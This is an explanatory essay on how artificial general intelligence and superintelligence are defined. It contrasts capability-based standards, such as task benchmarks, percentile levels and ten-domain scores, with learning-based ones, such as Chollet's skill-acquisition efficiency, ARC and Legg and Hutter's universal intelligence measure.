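# Whether AGI is judged by learning or by capability, and how it could pass into superintelligence without a clear threshold

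## What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, such as reading a contract or planning an experiment. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. Many of the largest AI companies have made AGI a target for the coming decade, and some people think it is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both spoke of AGI as having arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither tied the claim to a definition or a test.

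Without a shared definition, people can agree on what a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Some judge a system by which tasks it can perform and how well, regardless of how it does them. Others judge it by how efficiently it learns skills it wasn't built or trained to have. Both ideas date back to the term's early use.

### Where the term came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term. In 1964 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The blogger jefftk (2026) quotes this passage in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, along with the argument that made it famous. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion"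 would follow.

The earliest reported use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. He used the term for AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in practically any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in that work. The first known definition of AGI therefore includes both the ability to acquire knowledge and the ability to do human work.

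Gubrud did not expect machines to pause at the human level. He argued that even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability from the start. It would never tire, it could calculate quickly and recall stored facts immediately, and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. He thought it more realistic, though, that AI would develop through unexpected and only roughly humanlike forms, "bypassing human equivalence."

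The term spread separately through a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing the book around 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name, but nobody offered a better one, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The editors had also considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. They rejected it because it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The book was published in 2007 as *Artificial General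 Intelligence*, and a small research community took its name from the title.

That community was reacting against specialisation. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that most of the field was building "narrow AI", programs for a single area such as playing chess, diagnosing illness, driving a car or proving theorems. They granted that some of these programs worked extremely well, but they wanted general intelligence. In his web introduction to the field, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang writes that about forty researchers met at a first workshop in 2006 and agreed that intelligence ought to be studied as a whole, but not on how to define general intelligence or how to achieve it.

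Researchers disagree about whether the label "AGI" was useful. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games.

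### Generality and level

The "general" in AGI refers to breadth, which is different from skill. Musser illustrates the difference with two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and making it a thousand times faster would not make it more general. The first large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) were barely articulate, but they were much more general than a calculator because people could ask them for almost anything.

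In ordinary talk, people often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he calls superintelligence, or are asking whether the system is conscious. He judges AGI by the breadth of what a system can do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Someone who also requires human-level skill across that breadth can accept every fact in the essay and still reject its conclusion.

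Generality comes in degrees too. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, because any actual system, humans included, is better at some kinds of problems than others.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives two reasons to doubt that there is any "human level" of intelligence. People differ enormously in what they can do, so one has to say which human is meant. Intelligence also has many dimensions, which may be related quite differently in a machine than in a person, so an AI can be far beyond people in recall or arithmetic while falling short elsewhere. Researchers call such an uneven profile jagged. A jagged system has no single level to compare with a human's, so any overall verdict on it depends on which tasks the judge includes and how much each one counts.

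### Google DeepMind's working definitions

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines AGI and superintelligence fairly carefully. It sets out how AI might develop after it reaches the human level. Legg, who suggested the name AGI, is a co-author.

They use AGI to mean a system about as intelligent as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many things, because current models are. On this view, a system reaches AGI by improving at the tasks it still does poorly.

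Their ASI has to outperform large collectives of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an illustration, they describe hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and learning available in 2010. The fixed date keeps the standard from rising as better tools make people more capable. Without it, a group of humans could, in the extreme case, match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The definition assumes that experts confined to the technology of 2010 could not do that in ten years.

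The two points are very far apart. Ten thousand people working for ten years put in 100,000 years of labour, about 2,500 full careers, and the definition requires even more people, all of them experts. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A single ASI may also consist of millions of copies running at once. How much the human labour raises the standard must depend on the task, because the comparison is with the best result the humans could achieve under any arrangement, whether through one outstanding individual or a team of the ideal size. For chess, where extra people add little, the standard may be close to the best living player, while for developing a new kind of aircraft it is far above what any individual could do.

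A great deal fits in between. A system that performed at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would be well past this AGI and well short of this ASI, and Genewein and colleagues say that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence already. They leave the middle ground unlabelled on purpose. They think of intelligence as a continuum, for which a formal measure exists, and need only two points on it that lie clearly apart. Other writers have placed their own terms in the gap:

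| Term | Who uses it this way | What the machine has to match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Genewein and colleagues | The median person, on most cognitive tasks |
| "Full" AGI | Keep the Future Human | Top human experts, on essentially all cognitive tasks, while also acquiring new skills |
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good, quoted by jefftk | Any individual, in every intellectual activity and by a wide margin |
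| ASI | Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, on virtually all tasks |

AGI can therefore mean either an ordinary person's abilities or a combination of abilities that, according to Keep the Future Human, no human has. From here on, AGI without a qualifier means the lower standard.

### How a language model learns

People who argue about whether current systems "learn" often mean different processes by the word. A language model is a long calculation, and what it can do depends on the values of billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

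Pretraining largely determines the model's weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, which lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts, and skills such as translation that nobody programmed in. Developers usually then train it further with worked examples and tasks that reward success, and freeze the weights before releasing it.

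In-context learning happens after training, while someone is using the model. A model given the rules of an invented card game and two sample hands can often play a third, without any change to its weights. What it has learned depends on its context, the text it is currently processing, and is lost when that text is removed. Software around the model can save notes and feed them back in the next day. This helps a good deal, though it is more like consulting notes than having practised.

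Updating a model's weights after release would make the change last. Developers can do this by further training, called fine-tuning, but they generally do it in batches rather than as the model works. New training can also damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers call a system's ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills from its own experience continual learning.

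Whether a model with frozen weights can still learn depends on whether in-context learning counts as learning or whether learning requires lasting change. It also depends on what we take the learner to be. Genewein and colleagues compare current AI with a theoretically ideal learner, and say that the proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training algorithm, not the finished model, and that the fair score is cumulative over a lifetime. On that view, the learning happens in pretraining. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, while a person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words before adulthood. It compares worst with people on sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, although the comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and whatever evolution supplied in advance.

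### The two standards

Suppose two people apply for a job repairing lifts. One is an expert who has memorised every manual in print. The other has never opened a control cabinet but can learn a task after seeing it done once.

To apply the capability standard, the employer gives each applicant the week's list of faults and counts the repairs. The expert wins easily, and it doesn't matter how many years the knowledge took to acquire or whether it is closer to recall than to reasoning. This standard is attractive because it measures what customers and rival repairers will notice. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the faults, and an applicant who can repair every fault on the list may be unable to repair one that isn't on it.

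To apply the learning standard, the employer brings in a lift from a new manufacturer, with no manual, and watches who gets it running, after how many attempts and with how much help. Here the newcomer may well win. Wang was already proposing something similar in his 2006 paper *Artificial Intelligence*, where he argued that the field should study general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment and cope with insufficient knowledge and resources. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet; it would have read far less than people have and would learn much better than they do. The drawback of this standard is that a superb learner who has not yet learned anything cannot repair a lift.

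The standards overlap. A capability test can include learning something new, as when an employer adds "work out the new lift" to the list of faults, and the definition of "full" AGI in the table does roughly that. A fast learner also becomes an expert, given time. The sharpest disagreement is over pretrained systems. They have been trained on nearly everything on record, so good performance is weak evidence that they could cope with something new.

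### Three claims about what lies beyond

Much of the argument about superintelligence rests on three claims, and each of them leans on these definitions.

Human ability is not a natural ceiling. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count collectives of AI systems as well as single systems. They expect any limit to come from diminishing returns or from hard limits on computing power. There is no obvious reason for either to take effect at the median person's level of ability.

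There may be no identifiable moment when AGI becomes superintelligence. If intelligence is a continuum and machines' abilities are uneven, a system will surpass the median person, the best expert and the whole research field at different times on different tasks, and the date of the transition will depend on who is judging.

The boldest claim is that AI could go directly from less than general to superintelligent, with no human-level stage between. A sub-general system is strong in many domains but lacks some ability that general intelligence requires, such as continual learning. If it gained that ability only after far surpassing people at nearly everything else, the change that made it general might also make it superintelligent, or very nearly so. Gubrud's remark about bypassing human equivalence is an early example of a related idea. How bold the claim is depends on the definitions used.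 The gap between the median person and ten thousand experts is large, but it is much smaller if AGI must already match the top experts in every field.

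## Judging general intelligence by what a system can do

Anyone who judges a machine by its capabilities has to choose the tasks and the people to compare it with, and decide how to combine the results into a yes or no. Most definitions of AGI specify one of these choices carefully and give little detail on the other two. Two testers can therefore get the same results from the same tests on a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

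### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test whether a system outperforms the people who do paid work at more than half of it, someone would need a list of all such work and a way to weight it, perhaps by hours or wages. The charter provides neither, and it doesn't specify whether jobs like nursing and plumbing count or only desk work.

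An easier way to apply a definition of this kind is to watch employers. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, asks whether you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and thinks the answer is clearly no. This test is useful because employers have money at stake and will notice failures that a test designer never thought of. But hiring also depends on price, law and habit, so a machine could be good enough for a job long before anyone hires it.

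The list of valuable work changes too, partly because of automation. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Machines took over much of the labour, food became cheap, and people moved into work that machines could not do. If that pattern continues, a system could outperform people at most of the work of 2018 and still fall short on the work of 2040. Genewein and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their definition of superintelligence by limiting the human experts to the technology of 2010, and a charter could avoid it by naming a year.

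OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a purely financial definition, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that narrow technologies can make profits on that scale. The iPhone, for example, has generated billions without being generally intelligent.

### Levels and percentiles

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold for AGI with a scale. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while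 a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Below these levels is "Emerging", where Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of the time. They rate narrow systems on the same scale, so AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is a "Virtuoso" with almost no generality.

Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who are "skilled" at the task, so their "Competent" level is harder to reach than Genewein and colleagues' AGI, even though both definitions use something like an average and cover "most" tasks. Suppose a model translates Finnish legal contracts with a few errors on each page. It is far better than the median person on Earth, who can't read Finnish at all, but it may be near the bottom among people who translate Finnish contracts for a living.

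Morris and colleagues deliberately ignore how a system gets its results. If AGI had to think or understand as people do, or be conscious, nobody could say whether a machine qualified, because there is no agreed test for any of these. They also judge a system only by what it could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. A model that could do a solicitor's job would count as capable even where the law reserves that job for humans.

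The levels are a way to report results and don't include a test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on them, argues that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare machines robustly with people. Without tests that do both, placing a model at the 90th percentile across most tasks means guessing how the model and people would perform on tasks they haven't been given.

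Some definitions compare AI with the best humans. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for a system that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. No human meets that standard, since a leading surgeon is not also a leading tax lawyer. It is close to "full" AGI in *Keep the Future Human*, and the separate name is useful because it keeps people from confusing it with ordinary AGI. Other definitions use the plain term AGI for a similar standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, including one that reserves the term for an AI that performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

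### Ten domains of human cognition

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to specify in advance which tasks to test, whom to compare the machine with, and how to calculate the score. They define AGI as a machine that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities ("versatility") and its skill at each of them ("proficiency"). They used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities, to identify what versatility consists of. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

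Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from the theory and gave each one ten points, so a total of 100 means AGI. The equal weights reflect uncertainty about how much each domain should count. The ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles gets no extra weight, even though it predicts people's performance on many other mental tests, because that correlation need not hold in a machine.

Each domain's points are divided among particular abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, four of the ten points depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The testers present the puzzles once in words and once as pictures. For each version, a model earns no points if it scores below the 50th percentile of people, one point if it scores between the 50th and 90th, and two if it scores at or above the 90th.

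| Domain | A task of the kind it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
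| Working memory | Update a list of numbers through several operations | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days after reading it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
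| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only these two models, although AI companies had released several newer generations since GPT-5. The 57 percent score is therefore not a measure of current AI.

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), by Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott, examined why GPT-5 lost points. On the pattern puzzles, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words than when given the pictures, which suggests that their errors came from visual perception and that their reasoning was sound. On a test of whether filmed events are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close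 most of the gaps, but they thought memory storage would need a breakthrough.

Their diagnosis also shows that the weights are less equal than they look. Because of weak vision, GPT-5 lost six points in visual processing, three in working memory, where some tasks use images, and apparently two in reasoning. Those eleven points, of the 43 it was missing, are one more than it lost for having no long-term memory storage. A single weakness can lower several scores when the abilities depend on one another, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge they do.

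### From scores to a verdict

A hypothetical system, A, earns full marks in eight of the ten domains and zero in the other two, long-term memory storage and auditory processing. It reasons, calculates and draws very well, but it can't follow speech or remember yesterday's conversation. A second system, B, earns 80 percent in every domain. In this example, the pass mark is 75 percent, whether it applies to each domain or to the overall score.

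| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average across domains | AGI (80%) | AGI (80%) |
| Majority of domains | AGI (8 of 10 pass) | AGI (10 of 10 pass) |
| Every domain | Not AGI (2 fail) | AGI (all pass) |

The two systems have the same average score. Under the majority rule, A counts as AGI despite its failures, and would still count if it had four. Under the every-domain rule, A fails, just as a system that scored zero in every domain would. The result also depends on the pass mark. If we raise it to 90 percent for each domain, B fails all ten, while A still passes eight and remains AGI under the majority rule.

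Definitions that say "most" work like the majority rule. These include the definition in OpenAI's charter, Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level and Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI. But they count jobs or tasks rather than domains, so whether A qualifies would depend on how many tasks need hearing or a memory. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter version of the every-domain rule. A system's score in each family of tests is its worst result, and it reaches a level only if it clears the threshold in every family. To reach the level labelled "AGI", it must also show sustained, autonomous self-improvement, which the other definitions don't require.

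Hendrycks and colleagues report progress as an average across domains, but their test for AGI is an every-domain rule, because a single point missing from the required 100 rules a system out. When Khoja and Hiscott forecast the arrival of AGI, they relax the requirement to a score above 95 percent. System A would still fail, but a model with six of the ten points for memory storage and full marks elsewhere would pass.

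There are rules in between. A generalised mean has an adjustable exponent, *p*, that controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. For ten domain scores x₁ to x₁₀, each between 0 and 1, it is

M(p) = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. For system A, eight of the terms are 1 and two are 0, so the formula reduces to 0.8^(1/p). The score is 80 percent at *p* = 1, 64 percent at *p* = ½ and 41 percent at *p* = ¼, and it approaches zero as *p* does. System B scores 80 percent at every exponent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the results over a range of exponents, which avoids having to justify a single one. On that measure, GPT-5's score falls from 57 percent to about 24 percent. The argument for penalizing imbalance is that in humans, an extreme deficit in one faculty usually causes serious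 overall impairment.

Whether it carries over to machines is less clear, and even among people it has limits. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. He needed care for the rest of his life but still scored above average on intelligence tests. A rule requiring competence in every domain would deny that he had general intelligence, which seems wrong. But an employer hiring someone to run a year-long project would care very much that he couldn't remember the previous meeting. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about a machine that scores 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage, which they describe as a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

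### Why judge by capability at all

The main attraction of this standard is that outsiders can check whether a system meets it. Someone who doubts that a model can find the errors in a set of accounts can test it on some. They do not have to examine the model's internals, settle what understanding is, or trust the company's description of how the model works. The system does not have to resemble a brain either. It would be odd to deny that a system could do a structural engineer's job because it reached the right answers by an unfamiliar method.

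Judging a system by what it can do also matches much of what people want to know. A firm deciding whether to replace its call centre cares about which calls the system can handle. A government worried about attacks on the power grid needs to know whether a model can plan and carry one out. The risk is no lower if the model had to read ten thousand times more than a human hacker to learn how.

Both examples concern a particular capability, though, and judging whether a system is AGI may reveal little about either. Hendrycks and colleagues separately list several dangerous or disruptive kinds of AI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure. They say some of these could arrive before AGI. They also warn that their score does not directly predict automation, because they measure core mental abilities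 and leave out the specialised know-how that employers pay for. The case for measuring capabilities is therefore stronger than the case for reducing them to a single label.

### The argument that AGI is already here

In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but we still recognise it as a general-purpose computer because of the range of things it could do. They expected later generations to recognise the first large language models as AGI in the same way, despite their flaws.

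The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego made a fuller case in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that people hold machines to standards they never apply to one another. In their view, general intelligence does not require perfection, since intelligent people make mistakes, or mastery of every subject, since no person has that. It also does not require a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. Without these requirements, they thought, the range and depth of what current models do is good evidence of general intelligence, much as we infer it in other people from what they say and do.

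After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Forrester published a version for business readers, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It announced that the model met a definition the research firm had published 13 months earlier. Forrester deserves some credit for keeping to that definition. But the definition has stages, and Forrester concedes that models at the first stage do not adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague does, which is very nearly the ability for which GPT-5 scored zero out of ten.

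Todd disputes the general claim by pointing to AI's jagged abilities and to the hiring test, which he thinks shows how much is missing. Some people answer that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right software around it. Todd thinks that some of the gaps are in raw skill, and that if the software doesn't exist yet, neither does the AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the narrower point that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested do not pass if a machine must match a well-educated adult across that adult's whole cognitive profile. This does not settle whether models released since then would pass.

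Much of this is the dispute between the majority rule and the every-domain rule in another form. Chen and colleagues are right that no human is good at everything, and an every-domain rule with a high pass mark would exclude a lot of people. Their point is weaker against a rule with a low pass mark, because nearly every healthy adult can remember what somebody told them two days earlier. A machine that can't do this lacks an ordinary human ability, and comparing it with people who don't know any number theory doesn't justify overlooking that.

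### Which tasks, and which people

No list of tasks can be complete. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their knowledge questions are selective and their examples specific to English, and they exclude physical abilities because they want to measure only cognitive ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human abilities but gives half of its generality score to an average of cognitive abilities and the other half to sensorimotor ability, on the ground that bodies are central to human cognition. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would get 50 percent. Neither choice is a mistake, but the psychological theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

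Testing abilities instead of tasks is supposed to help, because a finite number of abilities might lie behind an endless number of tasks. But *AI Evaluation* (2014) pointed out that an ability does not come with a clear definition of the tasks that display it, so somebody still has to choose them. The choice matters less with people, because human abilities tend to go together and we can learn a fair amount from a modest sample of questions about how someone would do on others. A pretrained model may do very well on the sample and badly on a closely related task, so its testers need to check far more tasks than they would for a person.

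Even when a definition names a human comparison group, the standard can vary from test to test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that psychometric definitions have a precise comparison group, the well-educated adult. But in the detailed scoring, a model has to match a typical well-educated person on fluency tests and reach the 90th percentile for full marks on the pattern puzzles. In chemistry it needs the top grade on an American exam for advanced school students, which often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better among those who sit it. Hardly anyone would reach all these marks at once, so many well-educated adults would fall short of the standard that is supposed to represent them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 percent describes a "highly proficient" individual and not merely someone with a degree.

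Testers could fix this by giving the whole battery to a few hundred graduates, publishing the distribution of their totals, and setting the bar at the median. An AGI score of 57 percent would be much easier to interpret if we knew whether the typical graduate scores 95 or 75.

### Contaminated tests and bought breadth

A model may have seen the answers to a test in training, because companies train on enormous amounts of text that can include published test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some companies also raise their scores by training on material very similar to the tests. Their defences are to rephrase the questions, to ask similar but different ones, and to keep some tests private, as they do with two sets of the pattern puzzles. For the same reason, they define each ability by a description of the task and treat a high score on a public dataset as provisional. The result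 therefore depends partly on the grader's judgement, and they accept that different graders may arrive at different totals.

Such precautions catch a model that has memorised answers, but they do little about the more serious concern, a model that has practised every kind of question in advance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that tests of this sort measure skill, which a model can gain from enough training data without any general ability to reason. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026), an independent author, grants that large models cover a huge variety of tasks but calls the result "broader narrow intelligence", because a person has to adapt the model to each new use by choosing prompts, training settings and sources of information.

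For many purposes, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its broad abilities. If a company has trained a model on the ten thousand kinds of office work that offices need, they can use it. Any weakness shows up only when the work changes, as tax work does when the rules change each year. A test on this year's rules can't reveal that weakness, even if the testers kept the questions secret.

### Learning as one of the things tested

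Morris and colleagues include the ability to learn new skills among the tasks that a general system must handle. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps that requirement in its version of their table and adds a middle column for systems that are broad but not general.

Hendrycks and colleagues go further and specify the test. Their domain of long-term memory storage covers the ability to keep learning from new experience, and they split its ten points among linking facts (four), remembering the gist of events (three) and exact recall (three). A tester might teach the model an invented cipher, introduce it to several fictional people, or show it a list of 10 to 20 words. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester starts a new session, which clears the model's context so that only lasting memory can help. The tester then asks the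 model to use the cipher, say which person is the botanist, or reproduce at least 90 percent of the list.

The testers also switch off external tools, so here the scheme judges how a model gets a result as well as the result itself. If only results counted, a model that wrote the cipher in a file and looked it up two days later would have done what the tester asked. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their own examples are very long contexts used in place of lasting memory and web searches used in place of reliable recall. They have a practical reason for excluding these substitutes, which tend to become expensive and fail when a task takes weeks of accumulated experience. But that is a prediction about performance, and a test that ran for several weeks with the tools switched on could check it directly.

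Even with these tests, learning makes up a small part of the total score. Memory storage is worth ten points, the same as speed, and working out an unstated rule from feedback is worth one. A model could miss all eleven points for learning and still score 89.

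## Judging general intelligence by how a system learns

For people who hold the learning standard, those eleven points matter more than the other 89, which mostly measure what somebody has already taught the system. Learning is hard to measure, however, because anyone who scores it has to decide how much help the learner had, when its training ended, and which part of the machine counts as the learner.

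### Skill and intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses chess to illustrate the problem. Someone who plays chess very well is almost certainly intelligent, because nobody is born knowing the game and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. The same inference doesn't work for a chess program, because its programmers may have built in the knowledge, or it may have played more games than a person could in a thousand lifetimes. With unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge, a developer can give a program any level of skill at a fixed task without giving it a general ability to learn.

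Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, and what it then experiences, into skill at tasks that require it to adapt. His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For a single task it comes down to

score = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is the level the learner has to reach, fixed in advance. Priors are the share of an adequate solution that the system has before training begins. Experience is the relevant information in the training that is new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after combining the system's starting state with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. If repeating what worked in training is enough to pass, the difficulty and the score are both zero.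 Chollet expresses priors, experience and generalisation difficulty relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

Suppose two learners have to reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game. Both start with a fifth of the solution, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6, and each lesson adds 0.02 of experience. One learner needs 10 lessons and the other 100. A third system has nine-tenths of the solution built in and needs a single lesson. With skill set to 1, these invented numbers give:

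| Learner | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (10 lessons) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Slow (100 lessons) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| Mostly built in (1 lesson) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The slow learner had ten times the practice, but its score is only about five and a half times lower because both learners started with the same built-in knowledge. The third system needed the least practice and has the lowest score. Its built-in knowledge lowers its score in two ways. It raises the priors, and it leaves at most a tenth of the solution to find, so the generalisation difficulty can't exceed 0.1. Someone who only wanted a system that plays cards might still choose it.

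Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. As a practical substitute, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after some transformation. The test-taker has to work out the rule and construct the right output for a new grid within three attempts. The puzzles assume only the kinds of knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, and Chollet kept some of them private. (The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games.)

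ARC is designed to hold priors and experience constant, and its score is based on the number of puzzles solved. A developer can write thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them, and the score doesn't account for this added experience. Chollet recognized this risk and recommended avoiding any task for which people can generate new training data at will, but it is hard to guarantee that they can't.

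*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet, who defines intelligence this way, offers the definition as a useful target for research and doesn't claim it is the one true definition. The doubt is still fair, because a seventy-year-old judge may learn a new filing system more slowly than her clerk, and few people would call the clerk more intelligent for that. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including Chollet's, and prefers the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions.

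### Performance in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, score only performance, yet their measure also ends up favouring learners. They define the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score. An environment, μ, is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

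The formula has no term for learning, but the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, with a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The simple program usually repeats the best action so far, but tries a random one a tenth of the time. It gets a higher score than Deep Blue because it earns some reward in a vast number of environments, while Deep Blue is superb at chess and useless in every other environment.

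Learning quickly also helps, because rewards count from the start. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between "up" and "down", and the reward halves each round. An agent that misses the first three rewards loses seven-eighths of the total. The two standards therefore converge as the list of tasks grows, provided the agent doesn't know which task it will face.

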